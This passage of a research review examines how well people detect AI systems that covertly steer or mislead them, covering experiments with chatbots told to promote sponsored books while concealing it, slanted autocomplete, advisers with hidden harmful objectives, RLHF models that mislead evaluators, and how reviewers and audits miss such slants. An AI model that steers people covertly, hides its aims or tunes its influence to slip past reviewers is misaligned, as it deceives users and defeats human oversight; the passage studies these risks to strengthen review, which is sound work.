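In the main part of Dratsch's experiment, at least 30% of the advice was wrong. In the other medical experiments, about half of the cases or recommendations contained an error for participants who received any wrong advice. Errors should be much rarer in professionals' everyday work. The screening studies suggest that this would make professionals less willing to reject advice, so they would probably correct a smaller share of the errors. The frequency of errors may matter less in these experiments than in baggage screening,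 because a physician with six cases has little chance to learn how often the advice is wrong.

The errors were also large in some experiments. In Dusunceli Atman's study, the wrong risk estimates differed from the reasonable ones by at least 33 percentage points. A subtly steered system could move an estimate by ten points and affect only the borderline cases. Experienced residents who rejected the large errors might well have accepted a change of that size.

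No patient's treatment depended on the answers, and volunteers may take less care over an invented case than a real one, which could exaggerate the harm from wrong advice. But the Boston radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory, so real consequences do not guarantee better checking. Qazi's physicians also had more than 12 minutes for each case, about four times as long as the agency's reviewers have for each page, which probably makes the harm look smaller than it would be under the agency's workload.

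The size of the effect also depends on how researchers score the answers. Jabbour's clinicians judged each of three diseases separately, so guesses would often have been right, whereas Dratsch's radiologists had to choose one of several categories. This may explain much of why the gap was 14 points in Jabbour's study and 37 to 60 in Dratsch's. With samples as small as nine radiologists, chance may explain some of the remaining variation. These studies therefore establish the direction of the effect much better than its size, and none of their percentages can be used to forecast how reviewers of AI text will perform.

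The researchers also decided what the wrong advice would be before the sessions began. It did not depend on what a participant already believed and could not change if she became suspicious.

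## Experiments in which an AI tried to steer or mislead people

A chatbot with a hidden aim can adapt its advice to what each person has just told it. In several recent experiments, researchers gave AI systems a hidden aim and measured how far people's choices or opinions moved, and some researchers also asked whether people had noticed the steering. Most participants were ordinary users, and nobody had asked them to look for anything suspicious.

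### A chatbot that promotes certain books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book to keep from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The software randomly chose a fifth of the books it showed to treat as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. One group used a normal search page with the sponsored books at the top. Four other groups talked to a chatbot that showed books in sets of five, with the sponsored one first. Each group had about 400 people.

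After choosing, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotion, and those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured. Salvi and colleagues scored each person by the share of named books that were sponsored, and gave a zero to anyone who had perceived no bias. The table gives each group's average score as "detection accuracy".

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
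|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and to conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chatbots ran on five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the results did not differ significantly between models. Putting sponsored books first had little effect. The share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbots were instructed to persuade them.

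The 17.9% is an average across two groups. Only 22.3% of people who used the persuading chatbot reported any bias, and on average 80.1% of the books this group named were sponsored. Everyone else scored zero. When the chatbot concealed its intent, 14.6% reported bias, and 68.0% of the books they named were sponsored. Most people who failed therefore didn't notice that anything was wrong, while those who did notice usually knew which books the chatbot was promoting.

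Detection accuracy is closer to the share of flags that are right than to a hit rate, because a person who names one sponsored book and overlooks three others gets a full score. There is no true false-alarm rate, because every group saw some promotion. The nearest substitute is the share of users who reported bias with the chatbot that described books neutrally, which its figures imply was about 10%. Only 37.6% of the books those users named were sponsored. If that 10% is used as the false-alarm rate, the d′ for noticing bias is about 0.5 with the openly persuading chatbot and about 0.25 with the concealing one, compared with about 1.4 for the radiologists in the Boston clinic. Some of the 10% may have correctly noticed that sponsored books came first, which would make the chatbot figures a little higher.

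Participants had evidence of the steering in the book descriptions. In the persuading group, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of the others. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average. The chatbot often gave the other books a caveat or a flat phrase that offered no reason to read them, and people were more likely to choose a sponsored book when it did. This is a correlation, since the chatbot decided when to use the tactic. The tactic resembles the lamp summary, which mentions a weakness of each of Norgate's competitors and none of Norgate's.

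Checking facts would have exposed very little of this steering, because demonstrably false praise was only three percentage points more common for sponsored books. Much more of the praise was plausible, but participants could not verify it from the catalogue, and the researchers had asked them not to look books up online.

People with a list of what to look for can recognise many of these signs. Two researchers labelled 75 book descriptions using written definitions of 11 persuasive tactics. Their agreement averaged 0.87, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed least, at 0.67, on whether a description was flat and perfunctory. This suggests reviewers could agree about excessive praise more easily than about neglect, which is the lamp summary's main fault. But the researchers had written the definitions themselves, and spotting a tactic in a paragraph is easier than deciding whether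 its author has a hidden aim.

### Labels and late disclosure

Participants who received a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often than participants who used the same chatbot without either. The difference was not statistically significant, though the margin of error includes reductions of up to about 12 points. The labels did not change how the chatbot described the books, except that it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

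Detection accuracy reached only 35.1%, which is odd given that on-screen labels showed the answers. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people registered the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. Alternatively, some people may have seen the labels but not regarded an open advertisement as bias, in which case the survey question underestimates what they noticed. Either way, more than half of a group that knew about the promotion chose a promoted book, though some may have simply liked it.

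The participants could also exchange their book for a dollar, and 30% to 39% of each group kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people reconsider. The share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups and about one point in the search group, so most of those who had wanted the book still did. If the same is true of more serious decisions, a reviewer who reports a slanted summary after the committee has read it may not undo much of its effect.

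Labels are a weak form of help, and researchers have also tried interfaces that expose manipulation and debates between AI systems.

### Stronger influence is easier to see

Concealment made the chatbot much less persuasive. Compared with a chatbot that described books neutrally, the one that persuaded openly raised the share of sponsored choices by 34.4 percentage points and detection accuracy by 14.3 points. The one that concealed its persuasion raised them by 13.8 and 5.9 points, about 60% less in each case. Both chatbots therefore raised sponsored choices by roughly 2.4 points for every point they added to detection accuracy.

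This seems to be because the concealing chatbot did the same things to a lesser degree. Salvi and colleagues estimate that differences in wording account for over 90% of the gap in influence between the two chatbots. Much of the wording that influenced people also revealed what the chatbot was doing.

Imperfect review is therefore more valuable than one would expect from its hit rate. If reviewers can catch strong steering but not weak steering, a system has to steer weakly to get past them, which limits the harm from each output. Over a long campaign, a system that conceals its steering would need about two and a half times as many conversations to achieve the same total effect as one that doesn't, and about as many people would notice it.

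That calculation rests on only two versions of a chatbot, and the difference in detection between them is small enough to be quite uncertain. It also counts detection as a loss for whoever is steering, but a customer who notices a sales pitch may just ignore it. The slant in the lamp summary only has to get past one reader, and a weaker slant could still be enough if the bids are close. Even the concealing chatbot nearly doubled the share of sponsored choices compared with the search page.

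As in the hiring experiment, a count over several hundred conversations might reveal a slant that a single customer would miss, because a real sponsor's books would tend to get longer descriptions. In the book experiment itself, counting by title would not have revealed a slant, because the software chose the sponsored books at random for each person.

### Slanted suggestions while people write

People in the book experiment knew that the chatbot was recommending things. Autocomplete is less conspicuous because its suggestions appear inside the user's own sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected both what its users wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards.

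*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two follow-up experiments on a total of 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the procedure. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in schools. One group wrote without AI help. Another saw AI suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing and could accept them with the tab key. A third read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without AI help.

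People who saw the AI's writing suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The suggestions had more effect than the list of arguments, so the arguments alone do not explain the shift. Opinions also moved among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested text.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier. Opinions again moved toward the AI's side, while the control group's did not. Most people who had the slanted assistant firmly denied that it had influenced them. Roughly three-quarters described its suggestions as "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

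Neither warning some participants about the bias before they wrote nor telling others about it immediately afterwards reduced the shift. Similar warnings have worked against misinformation, and the researchers had expected these to work too. Sterling Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may need the warning beside each suggestion as it appears. Salvi's labels were on screen the whole time and made little difference, but choosing a book is different enough from forming an opinion that warnings beside each suggestion are still worth testing.

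*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with AI, offers one explanation for the lack of awareness. Suggestions draw a writer's attention while she is still forming her ideas. When she adapts one to her tone and experience, the AI's framing becomes part of her reasoning. The study did not test whether this causes the change in opinion. If it does, rereading the finished essay would not help her much in noticing the slant, because the slanted parts would read like her own thoughts.

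This matters for reviewers who edit AI drafts rather than only approving or rejecting them. An officer who rewrites the lamp summary in her own words without opening the bids may become more confident in it, even though it still leaves out Norgate's penalties. Nobody has tested this with reviewers, and checking a text about suppliers involves a person's own opinions less than writing about the death penalty does.

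In these experiments, participants who were warned that the suggestions were biased had in one sense already detected the steering, but their opinions shifted as much as other participants' did. A reviewer who is swayed like this can still be useful, because she only has to flag the page. But if reading the page partly persuades her, she may no longer think it slanted enough to flag.

### Advisers with a hidden objective

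In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss financial or emotional decisions with one of three AI advisers. The neutral adviser had no hidden objective, the second had one, and the third had one plus a set of established psychological tactics. In financial decisions, 35.8% of people moved toward a harmful option after talking to the neutral adviser, compared with 62.3% for the adviser with only a hidden objective and 59.6% for the one that also had the tactics. In emotional decisions, the figures were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%.

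The list of tactics added nothing, so someone can steer people through an AI system without knowing much psychology. More than a third of people moved toward a harmful financial option even when the AI was neutral, so an organisation can't find steering by looking for individual bad decisions. If one adviser in 1,000 had a secret objective, learning that a client had moved toward the harmful option would raise the probability of steering only to about one in 575.

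Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) describes a small experiment with invented business decisions. Many participants noticed that the AI was trying to influence them, while others accepted its advice without checking it.

Checking for manipulative language may miss the conversations that matter most. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,035 conversations in which people asked an AI system for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing or whether to trust companies with their data. The AI had a harmful hidden incentive in some conversations, a benign one in others and none in the rest. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. An AI model then scored each transcript for manipulation, deception or persuasiveness, using several published methods.

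Of these scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness was related to how far people's beliefs moved, and its correlation was just 0.14. When the researchers asked AI models to predict the change in belief directly, the correlations were between 0.38 and 0.46. The comparison slightly favors the predicting models, because they were also given each person's starting rating. Someone who starts at 95 can't move up much, so a model could predict some of the change from the starting rating alone. People's ratings also shift for reasons unrelated to manipulation, and no detector of manipulative language could account for that. Still, a reviewer who flags only language that sounds manipulative would probably stop some harmless conversations and pass some that changed people's minds.

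People seem more likely to recognise manipulation when it breaks a social rule. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about 11 scenarios, each pairing a neutral chatbot reply with a manipulative one. In one, a person asks which colour of light is best for sleep, and the manipulative reply adds a list of lamps with prices. Participants readily objected to obvious commercial motives, false claims of authority and intrusive questions. They often accepted flattery, politeness and long-windedness as normal chatbot behaviour, especially when concentrating on a task or doubting their own judgement.

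Having a neutral reply for comparison should have made the manipulation easier to spot than it is in ordinary use. A reviewer of bid summaries rarely has a neutral version, and nothing in the lamp summary breaks a social rule, since it is polite, factual and short.

Good presentation may even help a slanted page get past reviewers. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. A slanted answer can have any of these.

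### People paid to judge answers

Two experiments from 2024 gave people a task much closer to a reviewer's. Both concern a common way of training AI systems, in which people rate a system's answers and training makes the kinds they approve of more likely. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from one that is only convincing, the training may reward answers for being convincing.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF teaches language models to mislead people. They hired 35 people through a freelancing site, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, to judge answers to questions about long stories. Each answer came with an argument for it. The evaluators could consult the story but had only three minutes per answer, too little for most people to read it all. Ten engineering and computer science students judged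 programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

The researchers trained the story model in two ways, once to score well with an automatic judge of answers to such questions and once with a judge of general human preferences. They trained the programming model to pass a few simple tests, which is roughly how the students checked programs. The table compares people's judgements of each model's output before and after training.

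| Task | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific judge | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general judge | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but people approved their outputs more often. In the first row, the share of wrong answers that evaluators caught fell from 59% to 35%. Evaluators chose between two answers to each story question, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than random guessing.

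Carelessness does not explain the drop, since evaluators used the full three minutes for story questions both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. The trained models' wrong answers had more consistent arguments and more convincing evidence, some of it invented and some real but selective. Wen and colleagues note that the selective evidence caused trouble even for evaluators who compared it with the story. The true but selective facts in the lamp summary would cause the same trouble.

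Later work cast doubt on the explanation for why the models became misleading. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the training code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The automatic judge did not see the story. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. When they used a newer model and gave both it and the judge the full story, training with the general judge raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained approval by sacrificing accuracy. They did not retest the other two set-ups, but found that the code had also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

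The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training makes AI systems misleading by accident. It has much less bearing on the evaluators' performance, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat their task. People with money at stake and the source in front of them approved about two-thirds of the AI's wrong answers about stories after it was trained, regardless of what made those answers persuasive. By 2026, whether training makes AI misleading by accident also mattered less for human review, because Salvi's chatbots steered people when given only a written instruction.

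Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, gave contractors 45 seconds to decide whether a solution to a school maths problem was correct. When they trained a model only to reach the right answer, its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, although the answers were still right. Contractors judged these solutions less accurately and more slowly.

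The researchers then trained a large model against a smaller one that checked its solutions. They rewarded the large model in one role for correct solutions that the checker accepted, and in the other for wrong solutions that the checker accepted. As training progressed, contractors found the correct solutions easier to judge. The contractors became worse at judging the deliberately wrong ones, but this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. The more readable model also solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers.

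An organisation could apply the first finding by requiring AI systems to write pages that reviewers can follow quickly. When honest pages are hard to read, a reviewer's confusion is no longer a useful sign that something is wrong. But every wrong maths solution contained a false step that a patient reader could find. Making pages easy to read doesn't protect against omissions in the same way, because an omission leaves no false step to find.

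### What a direct test of reviewers would need

Working reviewers could notice bias more or less often than the 22.3% of participants who noticed it. Salvi's book readers were not told to look for promotion until the session was over, and they had no special knowledge of the catalogue. A trained reviewer with a warning and access to the bids should notice more. But everyone in the persuasion groups encountered steering within a session of about 11 minutes. A reviewer in the national agency would encounter it once in 1,000 pages, and people are less willing to flag problems that are rare.

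The paid evaluators' task was relevant, but they looked for incorrect answers, and nobody asked them whether an answer served a hidden purpose. In some conditions, at least half of the answers were incorrect.

A direct test would start with pairs of summaries of the same bids, written by the same AI system with and without a secret instruction to favour one supplier. The researchers would need to show that the slanted versions change decisions. They could give each version to people acting as the committee and count how often the favoured supplier wins. A summary that changes nobody's decision would not count as steered, even if it looks biased to an expert. This would also avoid arguments over whether a summary is fair.

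The strength of the slant should vary from page to page. Researchers could then plot the hit rate against the effect on the committee to see how much influence a system could have before reviewers usually caught it. The other pages should include honest errors and fair summaries with an unusual emphasis, so that a reviewer who flags everything odd does not seem good at finding steering. Reviewers should also say what they think is wrong, as Salvi's participants did when they named books, because flagging a suspicious price would not count as a catch if the real problem was a missing penalty.

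Such a test takes many hours because steered pages are rare. To measure a hit rate of about 33% to within ten percentage points, researchers need roughly 85 judgements of steered pages. At the agency's prevalence of one in 1,000, reviewers would have to read 85,000 pages, which takes 4,250 hours at three minutes each. If one page in 100 is steered, the total falls to 425 hours, or about three working days for each of 20 reviewers. Comparing two ways of reviewing takes longer. To reliably detect a rise in the hit rate from 33% to 50%, researchers would need about 130 steered pages for each method, or 650 hours of reading per method if one page in 100 is steered. These are minimums, because reviewers vary in skill and pages vary in difficulty.

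A three-day trial would not show how reviewers behave after months with a system that is nearly always right. A longer trial could mix the steered pages into real work, as the Boston hospital did with its mammograms, and withdraw them before they reached a committee. It should record how often reviewers open the bids, since a low detection rate could mean either that they never looked or that they looked and missed the omission. More time or different incentives might get reviewers to open the bids, but if they look and still miss the omission, they need better ways to compare a page with its sources.

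Fixed test pages would still not account for a chatbot that adapts. If the chatbot could learn which of its pages reviewers had sent back, it might steer in ways the test never included, and the trial's hit rate would then overstate how often reviewers catch steering.

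## Audits of working reviewers in content moderation and journals

An audit checks decisions that reviewers made on the job, comparing each one with either a second person's judgement or a known answer, such as an error the auditor planted. Unlike most of the experiments described so far, audits involve real workloads, but without planted errors people can dispute which decisions were wrong. Content moderators, who decide whether posts may stay on an online platform, make quick decisions that a colleague can check. Referees, the outside experts who assess papers for scientific journals, read slowly, and several medical journals have tested them with planted errors.

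### What a second opinion measures

Suppose the national purchasing agency has a second reviewer reread some of the summaries a colleague has reviewed, and scores the colleague by how often the two agree. Each of them flags 33% of steered summaries and 1% of sound ones. If they flag summaries independently, they disagree about 2% of the time, almost always over a sound summary, and the colleague scores about 98%. Someone who approved every summary without reading it would score about 99%, because the two would disagree only over the roughly 1% that the second reviewer flags. The audit also counts a steered summary as a correct decision whenever both reviewers miss it.

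An auditor who opened the original bids would be a better judge. But with two steered summaries a day and a 33% hit rate, only about one approved page in 1,480 is steered. At half an hour a page, an auditor would need an average of 740 hours to find one miss. Checking a day's 21 flags takes about ten hours and reveals 20 false alarms. A random audit therefore finds false alarms much faster than misses.

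Complaints are lopsided in the same way. A person whose post a moderator removes, or whose paper a journal rejects, has a reason to object. Ellis and Tarrant would too if they knew how the lamp summary described them, but losing bidders may never see it.

### Moderators and their queues

By one estimate, hundreds of thousands of people moderate content worldwide, many of them in India and the Philippines and often employed by contractors. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) describes the job as regularly reviewing content and deciding whether to remove it according to set criteria. Platforms also use software to flag posts for human review. Moderators' decisions can be used to train that software, so their mistakes may affect which posts other moderators see later.

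Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in November 2018 that the company's review teams made the wrong call in more than one in ten cases, depending on the type of content. This figure combines wrongful removals with harmful posts that reviewers left up, so it can't be converted into a hit rate. It also measures decisions against Facebook's own rules, which outsiders may interpret differently.

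When software chooses which posts moderators see, an audit of their decisions covers only those posts. Moderators could judge everything in the queue correctly while harmful posts that the software rated safe never reached them. The queue also has a higher share of bad posts than the platform as a whole. Judging by the baggage and mammogram studies, this should make moderators more willing to flag a post than if they read a random sample. An organisation could use software to raise the share of steered AI outputs among the pages its reviewers read, but the software would have to recognise some sign of steering. The lamp summary looks like ordinary good work, so it might never enter such a queue.

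### False claims that become familiar

Moderators see many false claims more than once, and repetition makes a claim seem truer. Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*. To test whether it affects professionals, Lin and colleagues ran an experiment with 199 moderators during their shifts at TaskUs, a company that moderates content for large technology firms.

Participants rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them true and half false. After some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of those 16 headlines and 32 new ones. They judged 48.5% of the repeated headlines to be true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones, a difference of about one headline in 31.

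Repetition raised the moderators' belief in true and false headlines by similar amounts. In detection theory terms, this looks more like a shift in their criterion for doubting a claim than a loss of discrimination, the ability to tell true from false. Their discrimination was already modest, since they rated true headlines only 0.66 points more accurate than false ones on a six-point scale.

The researchers then tried a remedy on another 239 moderators. Some first rated how interesting the headlines were, as before, while others first rated how accurate they were. Those who rated interest later judged repeated false headlines to be slightly more accurate than new false ones, but those who rated accuracy from the start showed no such difference. The same remedy worked in larger samples of the general public in India and the Philippines.

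Rating headlines differs from moderating, where the question is usually whether a post breaks a rule. If moderators consider accuracy while answering that question, the job itself would provide some protection, but they might not consider it. Lin and colleagues suggest occasionally asking moderators to judge a post's accuracy even when that is not their main task. They tested the effect within a single session, so the results don't show how long the protection lasts or how much belief grows over months of exposure.

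A general warning seems to do less than the accuracy question. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026) found that warning people that some statements might be false did not significantly reduce the effect, whether the warning came before they first saw the statements or before the final test. Labels and other cues about whether a particular statement was true did change the effect. A warning also did not protect the people who wrote with slanted autocomplete suggestions.

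Repetition could lower reviewers' hit rate during a long steering campaign. The earlier calculation used a constant hit rate, so the chance of at least one catch rose with the number of steered outputs. But a reviewer who reads fifty summaries praising Norgate's quick repairs may find the fifty-first more believable. The shift in Lin and colleagues' experiment was small and followed a single earlier exposure, so it would not cancel the benefit of more chances. They cite evidence that the effect grows with further exposures, but nobody has measured it for an AI system that repeats the same slant in different words.

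### Errors planted in medical papers

Journal referees review fewer items than content moderators and have much more time for each. In a study published in 1998, Godlee and colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, was about to publish, and sent it to about 420 of the journal's referees. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two errors. No referee found more than five, and 16% found none.

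The researchers had divided the referees into groups to test two reforms. Some referees did not know who had written the paper, and some had to sign their reports. Neither change affected the number of errors they found. One group did not know it was part of a study, and its performance did not differ significantly from that of the others. This makes the result a better guide to normal work, because referees who know they are being studied might read more carefully.

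In a larger test, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter and colleagues added nine major and five minor errors to each of three accepted papers and sent them to 607 *BMJ* referees. The referees did not know about the planted errors, according to Geekweek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report. Between 418 and 522 referees reviewed each paper. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of claims about the reliability of peer review, reports that the referees found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors (29% to 33%), depending on the paper.

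The error referees mentioned most often was faulty randomisation, which can undermine the comparison between treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection pointed it out, compared with fewer than 40% of the other referees. Finding the flaw probably led some referees to recommend rejection. But a referee who has found a fatal flaw also has little reason to list the rest, so these studies may underestimate what referees noticed, because they count only the errors that referees wrote down.

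The referees also differed considerably in how many major errors they found. If every referee had had the same 29% chance of finding each one, the number found would have had a standard deviation of about 1.4. The actual figure was 1.9 for the paper with the lowest average. This implies that individual hit rates varied by around 16 percentage points either side of the average, so a typical strong referee found more than 40% of the major errors and a typical weak one fewer than 15%. An organisation that knew which of its reviewers were strong could give them the most important outputs, but a single test of nine errors would be a very unreliable way to identify them.

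A referee who catches each error 29% of the time would miss all nine errors in a paper only about 5% of the time, if the chances were independent. Catching one serious flaw can be enough to stop publication. A steered summary may depend on a single omission, which one reviewer would miss 71% of the time at the same hit rate. Two independent reviewers would both miss it about half the time, and more often if they shared blind spots. Journals that rely on several referees are therefore better protected against papers with many errors than against good papers with one well-placed fault.

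Neither study provides a false-alarm rate, because every paper contained planted errors. Referees may also have criticised sound parts of the papers, which would not have affected the count.

### Missing information

Planted errors are usually mistakes on the page, but real papers also leave out things that readers need, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* (2015) reports that referees reviewing a set of randomised trials identified only a fifth of these gaps and other reporting deficiencies. This is lower than the hit rates for planted errors, which suggests that omissions may be harder to notice than mistakes. The comparison is loose because the papers and the types of fault were different, and a referee may notice a minor gap without mentioning it.

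In medical research, at least, reviewers can check the report of a randomised trial against CONSORT, a widely used guideline that lists what it should include. Chauvin et al. (2019) trained early-career researchers to use an online tool based on CONSORT, who were then more likely to detect inadequate reporting than the journals' usual review process. A complete list lets someone with little experience notice a missing item. It may also have helped that checking the list was their assigned task, whereas an ordinary referee also has to judge whether the research is interesting and the conclusions follow.

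A list of this kind would make the lamp summary easier to check. If every bid summary had to cover repair times, price, penalties, and which contracts ended early and why, a reviewer could see that Norgate's penalties were missing without first suspecting anything. But the list would have to name the right facts in advance. A system with access to the list could include every item and still slant the summary through emphasis, or omit an important fact that was not on the list.

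### What training added

The 2008 study grew out of a trial of training. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) randomly assigned referees to attend a workshop, work through a self-taught package on what editors want from a review, or receive no training. Both trained groups then found significantly more major errors than the untrained group, according to a summary by ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes open practices in the life sciences. Six months later the researchers could no longer find a benefit. Training also made referees more likely to recommend rejection. That was reasonable because every test paper had serious errors, but the trial did not test whether trained referees would also reject sound papers more often.

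Later reviews reached similarly modest conclusions. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) combined four trials with 616 referees and found that training, feedback and mentoring had no overall effect on the quality of reports, although the trials varied and the margin of error was wide. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, found ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. Emails reminding referees to check items on a reporting checklist probably made little or no difference to how complete the papers were, so the success of the tool-assisted researchers may have depended on working through the list.

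Training whose benefit fades within six months could still be justified if an organisation repeated it. The trials don't show whether repeated training would keep detection higher, or whether the improvement faded because referees forgot the material or stopped expecting a test. If they stopped expecting a test, planting test items in their ordinary work might sustain detection better than another course.

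### AI models and the same kinds of error

Brian and colleagues used the planted-error method again in October 2026 to test 15 AI models. They used papers from the 2008 study and a second set based on randomised trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error, to reduce the chance that a model had seen the material in training. The models found between 53% and 96% of the planted errors, compared with about 27% for people, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 99% on the newer papers. The Russian science journalist Гоменюк (2026) reports in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* that the fastest model averaged 1.4 minutes per review and the slowest 16.3.

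The human figure comes from the *BMJ* referees in the 2008 study, who did not review under the same conditions as the models. It is a little lower than their hit rate for major errors alone, probably because it includes minor ones. Present-day referees might do better or worse, and people asked to look for methodological errors would probably find more than referees writing an ordinary report. Still, these differences would have to be very large to close a gap of nearly 70 percentage points, and even the weakest model found about twice as many errors as the referees.

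Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, marked the reviews against a fixed answer key without being told which reviewer had written them. Both come from Anthropic, which also makes the top-scoring model, so a shared style could have helped that model slightly. But a fixed key leaves much less room for such bias than a general judgement of quality would.

The number of unfounded criticisms also matters. A model that objected to nearly everything would find most planted errors but leave an editor with a long list to check. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, describes refereeing a paper for which an AI review ran to more than 30 bullet points. He also cites a survey in which authors at a large AI conference ranked nitpicking and excessive length among the main weaknesses of AI reviews. Li accepts that AI is good at spotting errors but argues that the planted-error test has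 little in common with ordinary review in the life sciences, where the main question is often whether the work is important and convincing.

Ratings of whole reviews give less consistent results than error counts. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. They also cite two comparisons with opposite results. Human referees raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*. At a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. A well-written review can get a high rating and still miss the main flaw, so an organisation that wants to know what its reviewers miss should plant errors and count how many they catch.

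The most important limit for steered outputs is that the 14 errors were recognised types of methodological fault. A model can learn from textbooks that faulty randomisation is a problem and look for it in any trial. There is no comparable guide to what belongs in a summary of three street-lamp bids, although a model could compare the summary with all 180 pages much faster than a person.

### Quick decisions and slow reading

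The *BMJ* referees in the training trial spent nearly two hours on each paper, more than 35 times as long as the agency's reviewers have for a page. Referees at the same journal still missed around 70% of the major planted errors. A medical paper is longer and more technical than a bid summary, so the times are not directly comparable, but the result is a strong reason to doubt that more reading time alone would catch steering.

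Moderators and referees probably miss things for different reasons. Moderators who have to decide quickly cannot investigate every claim, and they may stop questioning claims that have become familiar. Referees have time to investigate, but they also have to consider the paper's importance, argument and presentation. Few referees know every method in a paper equally well. Most papers are honest, so referees also have little reason to read each one as though someone had tampered with it. The studies measured what referees missed but did not directly test these explanations.

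The training trial offers some evidence that what people look for matters more than how long they read. Trained referees found more errors at first but took about as long as untrained ones. They averaged 117 minutes compared with 109, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The accuracy question also improved people's judgement in quick decisions, and it added little work because it replaced one rating with another.

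This is encouraging for organisations that cannot give reviewers more time, and the pressure on journals is growing. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that submissions to one large AI conference roughly doubled in a year to nearly 29,000. Still, a reviewer can direct her attention only to problems that she or her organisation has thought of. Asking about accuracy would not expose the lamp summary, because every sentence in it is true.

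## Records of people reviewing AI output at work

Software developers leave unusually good records of their reviews. On GitHub, a site where they share code, a person or an AI agent proposes a change by opening a *pull request*. Other people can comment on it, approve it or ask for changes before someone merges it into the project. GitHub logs who did what and when, and researchers have used these logs to study how people treat code that AI agents write.

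### How much agent-written code people review

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents opened in public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. The share with review records ranged from 5.4% for OpenAI's Codex to 51.2% for GitHub Copilot. Copilot's pull requests drew the most attention, averaging 3.6 human reviews and 0.43 demands for changes. Those from Anthropic's Claude Code waited longest for a first human review, a median of 12.6 hours against one to four hours for the other agents. Size probably explains much of the wait, since Claude Code's median pull request changed 495 lines and no other agent's median exceeded 96.

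Developers merged 83% of Codex's requests, so at least 77% of them entered a project with no review on record. The person who ran the agent may still have read the code before opening the request, or looked it over and merged it without filing a formal review. A review on record shows that someone submitted a verdict, but not how much they read first. Kraishan had no review records for human-written requests, so these figures can't show whether people check agents' code less than their colleagues' code.

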